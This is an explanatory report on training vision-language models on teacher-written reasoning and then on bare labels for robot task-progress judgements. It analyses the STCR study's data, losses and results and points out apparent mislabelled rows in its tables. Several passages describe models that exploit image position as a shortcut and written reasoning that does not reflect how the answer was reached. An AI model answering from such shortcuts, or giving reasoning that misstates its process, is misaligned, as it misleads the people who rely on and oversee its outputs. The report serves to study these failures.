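# Training vision-language models on written reasoning first and bare labels afterwards: is the reasoning internalised, and does it generalise?

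## What does it mean to train on reasoning first and labels afterwards?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an estimate of how far a robot has got with a job. Developers sometimes train a VLM in two stages, first on examples that write out the reasoning before the answer, then on many more examples that give only the answer. A planned order of training stages is called a curriculum. Developers hope the model will keep reasoning internally after it stops writing the reasoning out, so that it stays as accurate but answers faster and with less computation. Correct answers alone can't show whether the model is still reasoning internally.

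A task-progress judgement is a decision about which of two images from the same video shows a task closer to completion. For example, two photographs might show a robot folding a shirt. In the earlier one, the gripper holds the left sleeve and the rest of the shirt lies flat. In the later one, which is closer to the finished fold, both sleeves lie across the chest and the gripper has lifted the hem halfway to the collar. In *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on questions of this kind, first on written reasoning and then on bare labels. This report refers to their work as the STCR study, after its dataset.

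### From two photographs to an answer

The STCR study started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's three parts. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. A small network called the merger then combines each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size the language model takes as input. The language model, which began as an ordinary text model, processes these vectors together with the text and generates the response. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the same three-part design, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

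By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 vectors. Two photographs of the shirt at that size would fill 2,048 places in the model's input, alongside a question of perhaps twenty words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the language model handles image vectors like the vectors for any other token (a word or fragment of a word). In the 7-billion-parameter version, the language model has 28 layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states.

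From the last hidden state the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It emits one token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In a VLM each factor also depends on the images. When the whole output is "Image 2", the answer depends almost entirely on one factor, the probability of "2" rather than "1". The model has to work out anything it uses about sleeves and hems within those 28 layers, before it produces that token.

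### What fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model that already has general abilities, using pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The usual procedure, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) states for a VLM, minimises the cross-entropy of the answer tokens. The loss for each answer token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

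The shirt question can enter this procedure in two forms. The input is the same in both: the two photographs and the question. As a reasoning example, its desired output might read:

> Contact: in image 1 the gripper holds the left sleeve; in image 2 it holds the hem, and both sleeves rest on the chest. Distance: the hem is a full shirt-length from the collar in image 1 and about half that in image 2. Orientation: the sleeves point outwards in image 1 and inwards in image 2. Answer: image 2.

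As a label-only example, the output shrinks to this:

> Answer: image 2.

Write x for the images and question, z for the reasoning steps and y for the answer, as Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) do in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, a study of text models. The loss on the reasoning example then splits into two terms:

−log P(z | x) − log P(y | x, z)

The loss on the label-only example has just one:

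−log P(y | x)

The reasoning stage trains the model to describe the images and then infer the answer from its description. The label stage trains only the direct step from images to answer, which the reasoning stage never trains. The label stage also doesn't directly constrain how the model reaches the answer, because any computation that raises the probability of "2" lowers the loss, whether or not it involves hems.

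According to Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, training on final answers gives a model feedback only on the outcome, while training on the steps can help it learn a general procedure. Their analysis concerns a small, mathematically tractable network that learns to imitate an optimisation algorithm, so it offers a reason to try the reasoning stage on photographs of shirts but doesn't show that the stage works there.

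### What the written steps contribute

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A VLM generates each step from the image, the question and all the earlier steps, as *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) sets out formally. Writing these steps helps a great deal on many problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared answering directly with answering after written steps on 25 text tasks. Asking for steps raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect varied widely between tasks. LLaMA went from 9% to 85% on grade-school arithmetic problems, but dropped from 63% to 53% on recommending films. It isn't obvious whether comparing two photographs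 is more like the arithmetic or the film recommendations.

Deng and colleagues distinguish two uses of written reasoning steps. During training, the steps supervise the model by showing it what to compute. When the model is in use, they serve as a scratchpad, where the model writes partial results that it can then read back as input. A model that stops writing the steps loses the scratchpad, but its parameters might retain what it learned from the supervision.

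It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the content of the steps. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on text models, reports findings that suggest this extra computation may matter more than the content. A chain of thought can also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a VLM that picked the right option on a geometry problem although its written reasoning never derived the relation needed to solve it. Qwen2.5-VL's developers had a related problem with their training data, where some steps ignored or misread the image, and they built filters to remove them. A model may therefore have learnt to write sound remarks about sleeves without its answer ever depending on them, in which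 case there is no reasoning to internalise.

### Why developers want to leave the steps out

Labels for task progress are easy to produce. If a robot succeeds in folding a shirt, a later frame of the video is normally closer to completion than an earlier one, so a program can label millions of pairs from the frame numbers. This is weak supervision, which means training on labels that are easy to produce, coarse or noisy. Some will be wrong, because a robot that drops a sleeve and starts again can be further from completion in the later frame. To produce reasoning steps, a person or a capable model has to look at every pair and write about it.

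Answering without written reasoning is also faster. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison, LLaMA wrote about 200 tokens per question with a chain of thought and Qwen about 245, while each wrote about one token without it. Deng and colleagues found that a small text model that had learnt to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing its working ran 11 times faster than one that wrote it out, at about the same accuracy. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied VLMs adapted to control robot arms. Those that wrote out their reasoning managed 1 to 1.2 actions per second, compared with 3.5 or more for those that acted directly.

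Dropping all the reasoning steps at once between training stages is one way to save the time spent writing them. Deng and colleagues remove them gradually, a few tokens at a time. Other researchers replace the written steps with latent tokens, which are continuous vectors the model produces. Some developers accept the delay and keep the reasoning written. They use outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and leaves the model free to write what it likes beforehand.

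### Three things that can happen

Suppose a VLM has been through both stages and now answers the shirt question in one word, usually correctly. It might still compute the steps. A hidden state would represent "the hem is nearer the collar in image 2", and the answer would follow from it. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines implicit reasoning as producing a hidden trace from which the model then derives its answer. Every neural network has hidden states between input and output, though, so the idea needs a stricter condition to mean much. Internalised reasoning here means intermediate steps that the model computes in its hidden states without writing them, and on which its answer depends.

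Alternatively, the model might keep the visual features it learned in the reasoning stage without using the reasoning steps. Writing about contact and distance thousands of times should make the network good at representing them. The label stage could then link those features directly to the answer, with no intermediate conclusions. Chen and colleagues propose improved internal representations as one explanation of why reasoning data helps robots. If that is the main benefit, generating the steps when the model is in use should matter less.

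Alternatively, the label stage might teach the task from scratch. With enough labels, a model may learn to make sound visual judgements without drawing on the earlier stage. It may also learn a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in training without the intended reasoning. For example, if the training pairs always show the frames in time order, the model can get every answer right by choosing the second image.

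These outcomes lead to different expectations:

| | Accuracy on familiar tasks | Reversed image order | Changes to hidden states | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internalised steps** | Better than the same label training without a reasoning stage | Little difference | Altering an intermediate conclusion alters the answer to match | Holds up where the same steps apply |
| **Retained features** | Also better, probably most when labels are few | Depends on the order of images in the label data | Altering a feature can shift the answer, but no intermediate conclusion controls it | Holds up where the features still point the same way |
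| **Relearned labels** | No lasting advantage over label training alone | Large drop if the shortcut is position, otherwise perhaps none | With a shortcut, altering contact or distance does little and altering the shortcut's cue flips the answer | With a shortcut, falls to chance or below when the cue is absent or misleading |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. It should be compared with that of a control, a copy of the same starting model trained on the same labels for just as long but without the reasoning stage. Even if the model trained on reasoning first is clearly more accurate than the control, either internalised steps or retained features could explain the difference.

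Reversing the images is a sharper test of whether a model relies on their position. The forward-reverse gap is the difference in accuracy when the same two images appear in time order and in reversed order. A model that always picks the second image scores 100% forward and 0% reversed. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B came close to this pattern before any fine-tuning, with 83.73% forward and 23.21% reversed, an average of about 53%, barely above chance. A developer can remove the incentive to rely on position by showing each training pair in both orders, but the model can still use other cues. For example, the robot's arm may tend to be nearer its resting position late in a video, in which case choosing the image with the arm drawn back works equally well in either order. A small gap therefore rules out little beyond reliance on position.

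Distinguishing internalised steps from retained features requires examining the model's hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a property from these states, such as whether the gripper touches the hem. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the answer depends on it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper on text models, therefore treats probe results as merely predictive unless a successful causal experiment backs them up. In one such experiment, called activation patching, Mehrafarin and Konstas save hidden states from a run in which a text model writes its steps, paste one of them into a run in which the same model answers directly, and check whether the answer changes. For the shirt, one might paste in the state from a pair where the hem is nearer the collar in image 1. If the model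 has internalised the comparison, its answer should switch to image 1.

In practice, these two outcomes may differ little. The reasoning about the shirt is only three short observations and a verdict. A network that represents contact, distance and orientation well, then weighs them in a layer or two, is arguably doing all of that reasoning. The distinction matters more for problems with long chains of reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before.

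It also shows out of distribution, meaning on inputs that differ from the training data in task, setting, length or format. If the robot now has to unfold the shirt and hang it up, the relevant observations are the same, but sleeves across the chest mean that the job has hardly begun. A model that compares each image with the goal could handle this, but one that has tied "sleeves in" directly to "nearly done" would get the order backwards, even though its visual features still worked. A model could also do both, computing the steps for folding, where it had plenty of reasoning examples, and using a shortcut for packing boxes.

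## How is a curriculum from written reasoning to labels built?

In the STCR study, Yang and colleagues turned videos of robots at work into 34.7 million training examples, some with written reasoning and some with only a label, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the first kind and then the second. The same group describes similar recipes in two further papers, which supply details missing from the first. *From Perception to Planning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third stage for long tasks and gives the loss for every stage. *EgoTSR++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the labels more carefully and examines what happens when a robot makes mistakes. The papers aren't independent, and the STCR study and *From Perception to Planning* probably describe the same models, since they report accuracies that are identical to the decimal place after both the reasoning stage and the label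 stage.

### From robot videos to image pairs

The videos come from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings of real robots carrying out 217 tasks (OpenDriveLab, *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo*, 2025). *SpatialLogic-Bench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of task-progress judgement that the same group built from these videos, gives the collection's total length as 2,976 hours, so an average recording lasts about 11 seconds.

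For the STCR study, Yang and colleagues kept one frame in ten from each video. Consecutive frames look almost identical, and much of the difference between them is camera shake, so dropping most of them makes it more likely that something visible has happened between one frame and the next. A program also trimmed the end of many videos, where the robot has finished its task and is moving its arm back to rest. The researchers then slid a window along each video and paired the first and last frames in the window. These are 5 to 16 retained frames apart, or roughly 1.7 to 5.3 seconds if the camera records 30 frames a second.

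A short video with 29 retained frames yields 222 pairs at those gaps, or 444 examples when each pair appears in both orders. The dataset averages about 436 examples for each of its 79,610 task instances, or 34.7 million in total. It covers a reasonable range of work (a quarter is picking and placing, a fifth packing, a tenth handling garments), but the total overstates its variety, since hundreds of examples can show the same few seconds of the same robot and shirt. The researchers assigned each recording to training or testing before cutting it into pairs, to keep near-duplicates of training examples out of the evaluation.

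Half of the examples show the earlier frame first and half show the later frame first. With this balance, a rule such as "choose the second image" earns nothing in training. Suppose a model ignores the pictures and always gives probability p to the second one. Its average loss over the two copies of a pair is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which never falls below 0.69, the loss of a coin toss. To do better, the model has to find something in the images themselves.

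Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this balance in *EgoTSR++*. A model trained on pairs only in time order scored 83.5% on forward pairs and 60.4% on reversed ones. Training on every pair in both orders raised the scores to 84.1% and 78.2%. Using a random order for each pair made the gap slightly smaller, but both scores were lower than with both orders (78.9% and 74.6%).

### Labels from the clock

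*EgoTSR++* derives the label from the order of the frames in the video. If frame a comes from time t_a and frame b from time t_b, the correct answer is the later frame, which is b when t_a < t_b and a when t_a > t_b. Swapping the frames' positions in the question doesn't change which frame is correct.

The rule assumes that robots make steady progress, so Yang and colleagues restrict it to successful recordings in which progress is "approximately monotonic", meaning that the robot rarely goes backwards. Even in those, elapsed time can be a poor guide to progress. If the robot pauses, for instance, and nothing relevant changes between two frames, neither is closer to completion, but the rule still labels one as closer. A model can lower its loss on such a pair only by using cues unrelated to the task, such as a slight drift of the arm. Keeping one frame in ten and requiring a minimum gap makes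 these pairs rarer but doesn't exclude them.

A robot may also undo a step. If it unfolds a badly creased sleeve to fold it again, the later photograph looks less like a folded shirt than the earlier one. But the robot is arguably closer to success than when it was stuck with a bad fold, so the right label depends on whether "closer to completion" refers to how the shirt looks or how much work remains.

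Failed attempts are less ambiguous, because a pair of frames from just before and just after a robot drops the shirt gets the wrong label. Inspection at the source removes some of these. OpenDriveLab mentions that people verified the AgiBot recordings, and *RoboMIND* (2024), a paper on another robot dataset, describes 5,000 failed runs that inspectors filtered out, including one in which an operator had apparently triggered the gripper by accident. But inspectors looking for runs that end badly would probably accept one in which the robot drops the shirt, picks it up and finishes the job.

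Showing each pair in both orders does not correct these errors, because both copies wrongly favour the same frame. These errors are also more harmful than random ones. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, the best a model could do is give the true answer a probability of 0.95, and it would still choose the right image. Labels based on the clock are wrong in the same way whenever the same kind of event happens, so a model could learn that a crumpled shirt on the table is a sign of progress.

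Wrong labels seem to be rare in the tasks tested. *SpatialLogic-Bench* also treats the later frame as correct, and human judges agreed with that answer on 97.3% of pairs at the narrowest window and on all pairs at windows of 10 or more. Some of the disagreement will be human error. But on successful recordings, the image closer to completion is nearly always the one later in the video, so a model can't learn the difference from the labels.

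Recordings of failures can show whether a model has learnt to judge the state of the task or only to recognise which image is later. A model that recognised only lateness would prefer the later image every time a robot lost ground. In *EgoTSR++*, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on successful recordings preferred the worse state in 32.8% of such cases, compared with 44.7% for Qwen before the training. These pairs come from only 24 videos, but they suggest that training on time order taught the model something about the state of the task. Adding labelled failures to the training data reduced the error to 23.4%.

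### Reasoning from a teacher model

Written reasoning is harder to obtain. Yang and colleagues considered it infeasible for people to annotate millions of frame pairs, so they used ByteDance's Seed1.6-Pro model as a teacher. They gave it a structured prompt to describe the fine-grained spatial differences between the two frames.

In an example from *SpatialLogic-Bench*, the written reasoning describes the robot's arm holding a red apple in image 1 and having released it in image 2, then gives image 2 as the answer. In the reversed version, the descriptions are swapped and the answer becomes image 1. This reasoning is rather thin, because it describes two scenes and gives an answer without explaining why releasing the apple counts as progress. If a model internalises text like this, it mostly internalises perception.

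The teacher is also fallible. In the STCR study's tests, a Seed1.6 model chose the right image in only 66% of pairs at the narrowest window, but in 98% at windows of 12 or more. To remove bad examples, the study showed each pair to a strong model in both orders and discarded the pair if the model chose a different photograph each time.

This filter removes verdicts that depend on position, but its effect on other mistakes depends on the teacher's accuracy and on whether its errors in the two orders are independent. A teacher that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would be right twice on 64% of pairs and wrong twice on 4%, so about 94% of the surviving verdicts would be correct. A teacher that guessed at random would give consistent verdicts on half of the pairs, and half of those verdicts would be wrong. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a teacher that mistakes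 a shadow for a fold in one order will probably do the same in the other.

The filter does not check the descriptions, so a teacher could misreport which sleeve the gripper holds and still pass by choosing the right photograph twice. The filter presumably also discards more pairs at narrow gaps, where the teacher is weakest. That may be one reason why the dataset has more examples at wide gaps than at narrow ones, even though any given video contains fewer wide-gap pairs. If so, the hardest comparisons have the least written reasoning.

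As a last check, people inspected the verdict and the steps in 10,000 randomly chosen reasoning examples. Yang and colleagues don't report how many passed, but they acknowledge that some noise and some of the teacher's biases may remain in the data.

### The two stages of training

The losses are those of the shirt example, for images and question x and answer y, with r for the reasoning that the teacher wrote. In the first stage, the desired output has a fixed layout of spatial details followed by the answer, and training minimises

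−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

*From Perception to Planning* writes the same quantity as a single term, −log p(r, y | x). Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token with the preceding tokens taken from the training example rather than from its own output. The model is therefore trained to answer after a finished description that it didn't generate.

The description makes up most of this sum. If it has 80 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, it contributes 40, while an answer with a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1. *EgoTSR++* instead averages the loss over the reasoning tokens and multiplies it by an adjustable weight, which sets how much the reasoning counts relative to the answer.

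The second stage starts from the parameters that the first one produced. The spatial details disappear from the desired output all at once, unlike in the gradual schedule that Deng and colleagues used for text models, and training minimises

−log p(y | x)

In the STCR study, Yang and colleagues tried twelve amounts of label data, from one seventh to twelve sevenths (about 1.7 times) of the amount of reasoning data. *From Perception to Planning* used 15 million reasoning examples and 16 million label examples. These ratios of labels to reasoning are modest for a method whose main attraction is that labels cost almost nothing, especially since a choice between two images carries at most one bit of information, while a description can specify dozens of details.

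It is unclear how much annotation work the labels saved in practice. The STCR study describes them as coming straight from manipulation videos, but in *From Perception to Planning*, Yang and colleagues say they made label examples by removing the reasoning text, which they call "information pruning". If that means deleting reasoning that a teacher had already written, the labels saved no annotation work, although someone else using the method could still save it.

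Both stages of the STCR run updated all of the model's parameters, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The work took about a month on 256 Nvidia H20 GPUs, or roughly 184,000 GPU-hours. *From Perception to Planning* adds a third stage with another 15 million examples, in which the model receives part of the reasoning as input, in the form of a written list of subtasks alongside the images, and again learns to give only the answer.

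### What the second loss leaves open

The conference abstract of *From Perception to Planning* describes the label examples as "weakly supervised tagging for internalizing reasoning". The second loss doesn't require the model to internalise reasoning, because r doesn't appear in it.

One model might compare the hems in its hidden states, while another uses only how far the arm has drawn back. If both assign the same probabilities to the right answers, they have the same loss, so the training objective does not favour the first. More label data helps only if it includes pairs for which the two methods give different answers, and there may be very few of these if the robots fold shirts in similar ways.

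Probability theory might seem to offer a way out. For any joint distribution over reasoning and answers,

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. If a model obeyed this identity, its direct answer would be the average of the answers it would have reached by writing. But a language model's direct answer and its answer after a description are separate predictions, made from different inputs, and they can disagree. In the second stage, nobody compares them. The target is the label from the clock, whatever the model would have concluded had it written its reasoning out.

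A developer could change the objective to make the comparison, for example by having the model write its reasoning for each pair and then training the direct answer to match the resulting verdict. This would train the two answers to agree, though the model might still reach the same verdict in a different way. Keeping some reasoning examples in the second stage would at least maintain the model's ability to write descriptions, which it could otherwise lose during the label stage without any increase in its loss.

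The switch also removes the scratchpad, including the hidden states at words such as "hem", which could hold what the model had worked out about the hem. Only the positions for the images, the question and the few answer tokens remain. The first stage trained the image positions, because the descriptions drew on them, so useful visual features could well survive there. Any conclusion the model used to reach partway through its description would have to move to an earlier position, and that move lowers the loss only if it makes the answer more accurate.

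### The case for a structural bottleneck

Yang and colleagues argue that reasoning should come before labels because a model trained only on labels will tend to learn whatever coincidence most easily lowers the loss, such as the position of the images. The reasoning stage is supposed to act as a "structural bottleneck". The model must first reduce the images to checkable facts about contact, distance and orientation, and then derive its verdict from those facts alone. They expect shortcuts to be harder to adopt after this stage because the model already has a way of solving the problem when training on bare labels begins.

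Many settings of a network's parameters may fit the labels equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on where it starts. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate makes small adjustments. If the network already represents contact and distance clearly, linking those features to the answer may take less adjustment than developing a new detector for some accidental cue. This prediction about the path of training could be true even though the second loss doesn't score reasoning. But a direct link from features to answer is also a small adjustment, so the prediction supports the explanation that the network retains features at least as much as the explanation that it internalises reasoning steps.

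Calling the description a "bottleneck" overstates how much the first loss constrains the model. The loss's answer term is p(y | x, r), so the model can still draw on every image vector when it predicts the answer. It can therefore ignore the description and use a shortcut even in the first stage. A true bottleneck would use p(y | r), and the model would have to answer from the description alone, with the images hidden.

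The opposite habit, relying on the written description, would also cause problems. A description in which the arm has let go of the apple nearly gives the answer away, so the model may learn to take its verdict from the text. The researchers wanted this behaviour, but it would be of little use in the second stage, where there is no text.

It is also unclear how much the bottleneck adds. Yang and colleagues are most concerned about the model using the order of the images as a shortcut, and balanced data already makes that order uninformative. The bottleneck would matter more for cues that still predict the label after balancing, such as the posture of the arm, but the reasoning stage may not offer much protection against those. One of the prompts printed in *From Perception to Planning* includes an instruction to concentrate on the state of the robotic arm and the target objects, so the model's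 descriptions could easily mention posture. Learning to describe the arm well makes it easier for the model to use posture as a shortcut.

A harder test of the idea would make the shortcut available during training. *EgoTSR++* comes close to this with a model that saw pairs only in time order. That model had apparently been through both stages, since the scores of the version trained on both orders match those of the group's two-stage model. It scored 83.5% on forward pairs but 60.4% on reversed ones, which indicates that it had partly adopted the shortcut. If it had adopted the shortcut completely, it would have scored near zero on reversed pairs. The reasoning stage may have prevented this, but the paper has no label-only model trained on the same time-ordered pairs for comparison.

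## Do the results show that the label stage builds on the reasoning?

The STCR study's final model is far more accurate than the same model after the reasoning stage alone, and it depends much less on the order of the images than untuned Qwen does. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the label stage extends a skill that the reasoning stage created. That goes further than their results, which clearly show that the labels taught the model a good deal, but not how much of that learning needed the reasoning stage first.

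### Accuracy after each stage

The test contains 35,660 episodes in 29 task categories. More than 10,000 involve household work such as ironing and washing dishes, over 7,400 take place in shops, and over 5,800 in warehouses. Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 83.73% accurate when the images are in forward order and 23.21% accurate when they are reversed, so it picks the second image about 80% of the time.

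The next table gives accuracy in per cent, by the number of retained frames between the two images:

| Frames apart | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After the reasoning stage | After the label stage | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 53.1 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 97.3 |
| **6** | 55.4 | 70.2 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
| **7** | 55.0 | 72.2 | 86.2 | 98.2 |
| **8** | 57.3 | 73.7 | 87.1 | 99.1 |
| **9** | 55.2 | 74.5 | 87.7 | 99.1 |
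| **10** | 56.1 | 75.6 | 88.6 | 100.0 |
| **11** | 56.0 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 100.0 |
| **12 or more** | 56.5 | 77.8 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The label stage removed roughly half of the remaining errors at every gap. At the narrowest gap, it also raised the model's score to 16 points above that of Seed1.6, which is from the same family as the teacher. The consistency filter probably made the reasoning data better than Seed1.6's score suggests, but a model that had only learnt to run the teacher's reasoning silently would still be unlikely to beat the teacher by so much. Some of the final model's skill must therefore come from the labels.

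At wide gaps, however, the final model does worse than both Seed1.6 and people. Its accuracy hardly rises once the images are 10 frames apart, and at 12 frames or more it still gets about one pair in nine wrong, while Seed1.6 is nearly always right and people make no mistakes. The changes in these pairs are large and obvious, so a failure to detect them is unlikely to explain the errors. Perhaps the model misjudges which changes count as progress in certain tasks, which reasoning about the goal ought to help with.

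The scores for people and untuned models are only roughly comparable with the rest, because they are identical to those in *SpatialLogic-Bench*, which has 28,250 pairs rather than 35,660 episodes.

### Which model scored 87.07%?

Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of supervising the model. Two use a classifier head, a small extra output layer that reads a hidden state and chooses between the two images without generating text.

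| Name in the study | Forward (%) | Reversed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoT-only (Ours)** | 83.80 | 90.33 | 87.07 |
| **CoT + classifier head** | 84.43 | 16.34 | 50.39 |
| **Classifier head only** | 80.30 | 9.92 | 45.11 |

They conclude that bare labels let a model exploit the order of the images, and that supervising the reasoning chain prevents this. The study's main claim, that the method cuts the forward-reverse gap from over 70 points to 6.53, also seems to rest on this table. The classifier's gap is 70.38 points, while untuned Qwen's is 60.52.

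"CoT-only" should mean the model after the reasoning stage, and the study describes it as a model that learnt only from reasoning chains. But that model scores at most 77.8% at any gap in the main results, so it can't average 87.07%. Elsewhere, the study gives the same three numbers, 83.80, 90.33 and 87.07, as the scores of the model trained on the most labels. When rounded, that model's accuracies at gaps of 5 to 10 frames (82.38, 84.80, 86.24, 87.14, 87.73 and 88.58) also match those of the final model in the main results.

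The scores in the "CoT-only" row therefore almost certainly come from the model after both stages. The row may have the wrong name, or someone may have copied the wrong scores into it. Either way, the row isn't evidence that training on reasoning alone reaches 87%.

*EgoTSR++* does report separate scores for reasoning alone. On a set of short-gap pairs, Yang and colleagues report 82.4% forward and 57.9% reversed, a gap of 24.5 points. A model trained only on labels has a gap of 3.2 points on the same pairs. These scores suggest that the STCR study's explanation is close to backwards, since a strong preference for the second image remains after the reasoning stage and is nearly absent after training on balanced labels. One possible cause is that the answer makes up so little of the first stage's loss that training does little to correct a biased answer.

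### Why the classifier failed

The claim that labels teach a positional shortcut then rests on the two classifier rows, and these are odd. The plain classifier chose the second image about 85% of the time, which balanced training data should have prevented. A model that always gave the second image a probability of 0.85 would have an average loss of about 1.03 on balanced pairs, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Weakening the preference for the second image would have lowered the loss, and that is about the easiest change for training to make. If the classifier did see balanced data, a lower loss can't be the reason it learnt to favour the second image.

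The classifier's average is also below chance. It chose the second image in 80% of the pairs where the second was correct and in 90% of the pairs where the first was correct. On a test of this size, random variation would move the score by only a fraction of a point. The classifier seems to have picked up some information about progress but used it in the wrong direction.

A fault in the set-up could produce both oddities. A new classifier head starts with random weights, which can favour either answer, and the study's low learning rate suits small adjustments to a network that already works. If the classifier used the same rate, it may have barely trained. The labels may also have been wrong. If the program swapped the images without swapping the answer, training would have rewarded choosing the second image every time. The same would be true if the classifier trained only on pairs in time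 order.

Adding reasoning to the classifier's training raised its average only to 50.39%, which is still chance level. Yang and colleagues attribute this to interference between the gradients from the reasoning and those from the labels. That could be right, but a faulty classifier would fail in both rows however useful the reasoning was. If the classifier was sound, the second row fits poorly with their theory, because reasoning supervision did almost nothing to stop the model from relying on position.

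### How accuracy changes with the number of labels

The most informative results come from varying the amount of label data after the reasoning stage. The first column of this table gives the number of label examples as a fraction of the number of reasoning examples:

| Labels | Forward (%) | Reversed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/7** | 56.32 | 55.23 | 55.78 |
| **2/7** | 34.63 | 94.15 | 64.39 |
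| **3/7** | 72.99 | 79.40 | 76.20 |
| **4/7** | 73.72 | 83.42 | 78.57 |
| **5/7** | 75.04 | 86.09 | 80.56 |
| **6/7** | 76.54 | 87.02 | 81.78 |
| **7/7** | 86.04 | 80.28 | 83.16 |
| **8/7** | 85.05 | 83.04 | 84.05 |
| **9/7** | 84.06 | 86.69 | 84.93 |
| **10/7** | 84.31 | 87.13 | 85.50 |
| **11/7** | 84.15 | 87.27 | 85.64 |
| **12/7** | 83.80 | 90.33 | 87.07 |

(The averages are the study's own. From 9/7 to 11/7 they fall slightly below the mean of the two columns, by half a point at most.)

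Accuracy starts the label stage at 55.78%, about two points above untuned Qwen. If this stage refined a judgement the model could already make, accuracy should start near the 74% the model averaged after the reasoning stage, and rise. Accuracy also barely changes with how different the images are, averaging 54% at a gap of 5 frames and 57% at 16.

With two sevenths, the model chooses the first image about 80% of the time, almost exactly as often as untuned Qwen chooses the second. From three sevenths onwards, the average rises steadily, though the position the model favours changes twice more.

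### Separating skill from position bias

The average understates what the model can see when it has a strong preference for one position. A simple model from signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each answer depends on visual evidence of strength s for the correct image, a fixed preference b for the second position, and random noise with a normal distribution. Forward accuracy F and reversed accuracy R are then

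F = Φ(s + b)  and  R = Φ(s − b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for s gives

s = ½ [Φ⁻¹(F) + Φ⁻¹(R)]

and Φ(s) is the accuracy the model would have with no preference for either position.

This comes to 55% for untuned Qwen, 56% with one seventh, 72% with two sevenths, and 76% with three sevenths. The formula is crude, because real errors depend on the task and needn't follow a normal distribution. But the results suggest that the model with two sevenths was already fairly good at telling the images apart, and that a preference for the first image hid this. The same calculation gives 71% for the reasoning-only model in *EgoTSR++*, which was tested on a different set of pairs.

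So the flip in position bias is weaker evidence against a transferred skill than it looks. The row above it is stronger evidence, because the model shows hardly any skill with one seventh as many labels as reasoning examples.

### What could explain the low start?

One explanation is that early label training damaged what the model had learnt. Another is that the model could never make the judgement without writing out its reasoning first. After the reasoning stage, it presumably answered the test questions by describing the images first, as it had been trained to. That stage never trained it to answer directly from the images, so its direct answers may have been near chance even before label training began.

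Testing the model right after the reasoning stage, by having it answer without writing out its reasoning, would help to separate these explanations and would take almost no extra work. The study doesn't report this score, as its series starts at one seventh of the labels. A score near 55% would mean that the skill had not yet carried over to direct answers and that the labels destroyed nothing. A score near 74% would mean that the skill had carried over and that the label stage at first damaged it.

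The training schedule makes the first of these more likely. Yang and colleagues used a batch size of 8 and accumulated gradients over two steps. If that batch size is per GPU, as it almost certainly is, each update covered 4,096 examples across the 256 GPUs. *From Perception to Planning* gives the number of reasoning examples as 15 million, so the smallest label set, one seventh of that, is about two million labels, or roughly 500 updates. The learning rate rises from zero to its peak over the first 1,000 updates, so on these figures the model with the fewest labels stopped halfway through the warm-up and may have changed very little since the reasoning stage. Its score of 55.78% would then be a fair estimate of the effect of the reasoning stage alone, and would mean that this stage hardly prepares a model to answer directly.

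The same arithmetic puts the model trained on two sevenths of the data at about 1,000 updates, just as the learning rate peaked, when a large swing in its preferences is plausible. In *From Perception to Planning*, Yang and colleagues describe accuracy in the two image orders fluctuating as training data increases, and call this "oscillatory convergence". If the rows in the table are checkpoints from one run, the flip may be temporary. It would be harder to explain in a separate run that had completed its own learning-rate schedule, because balanced labels give a model no reason to end up favouring the first image.

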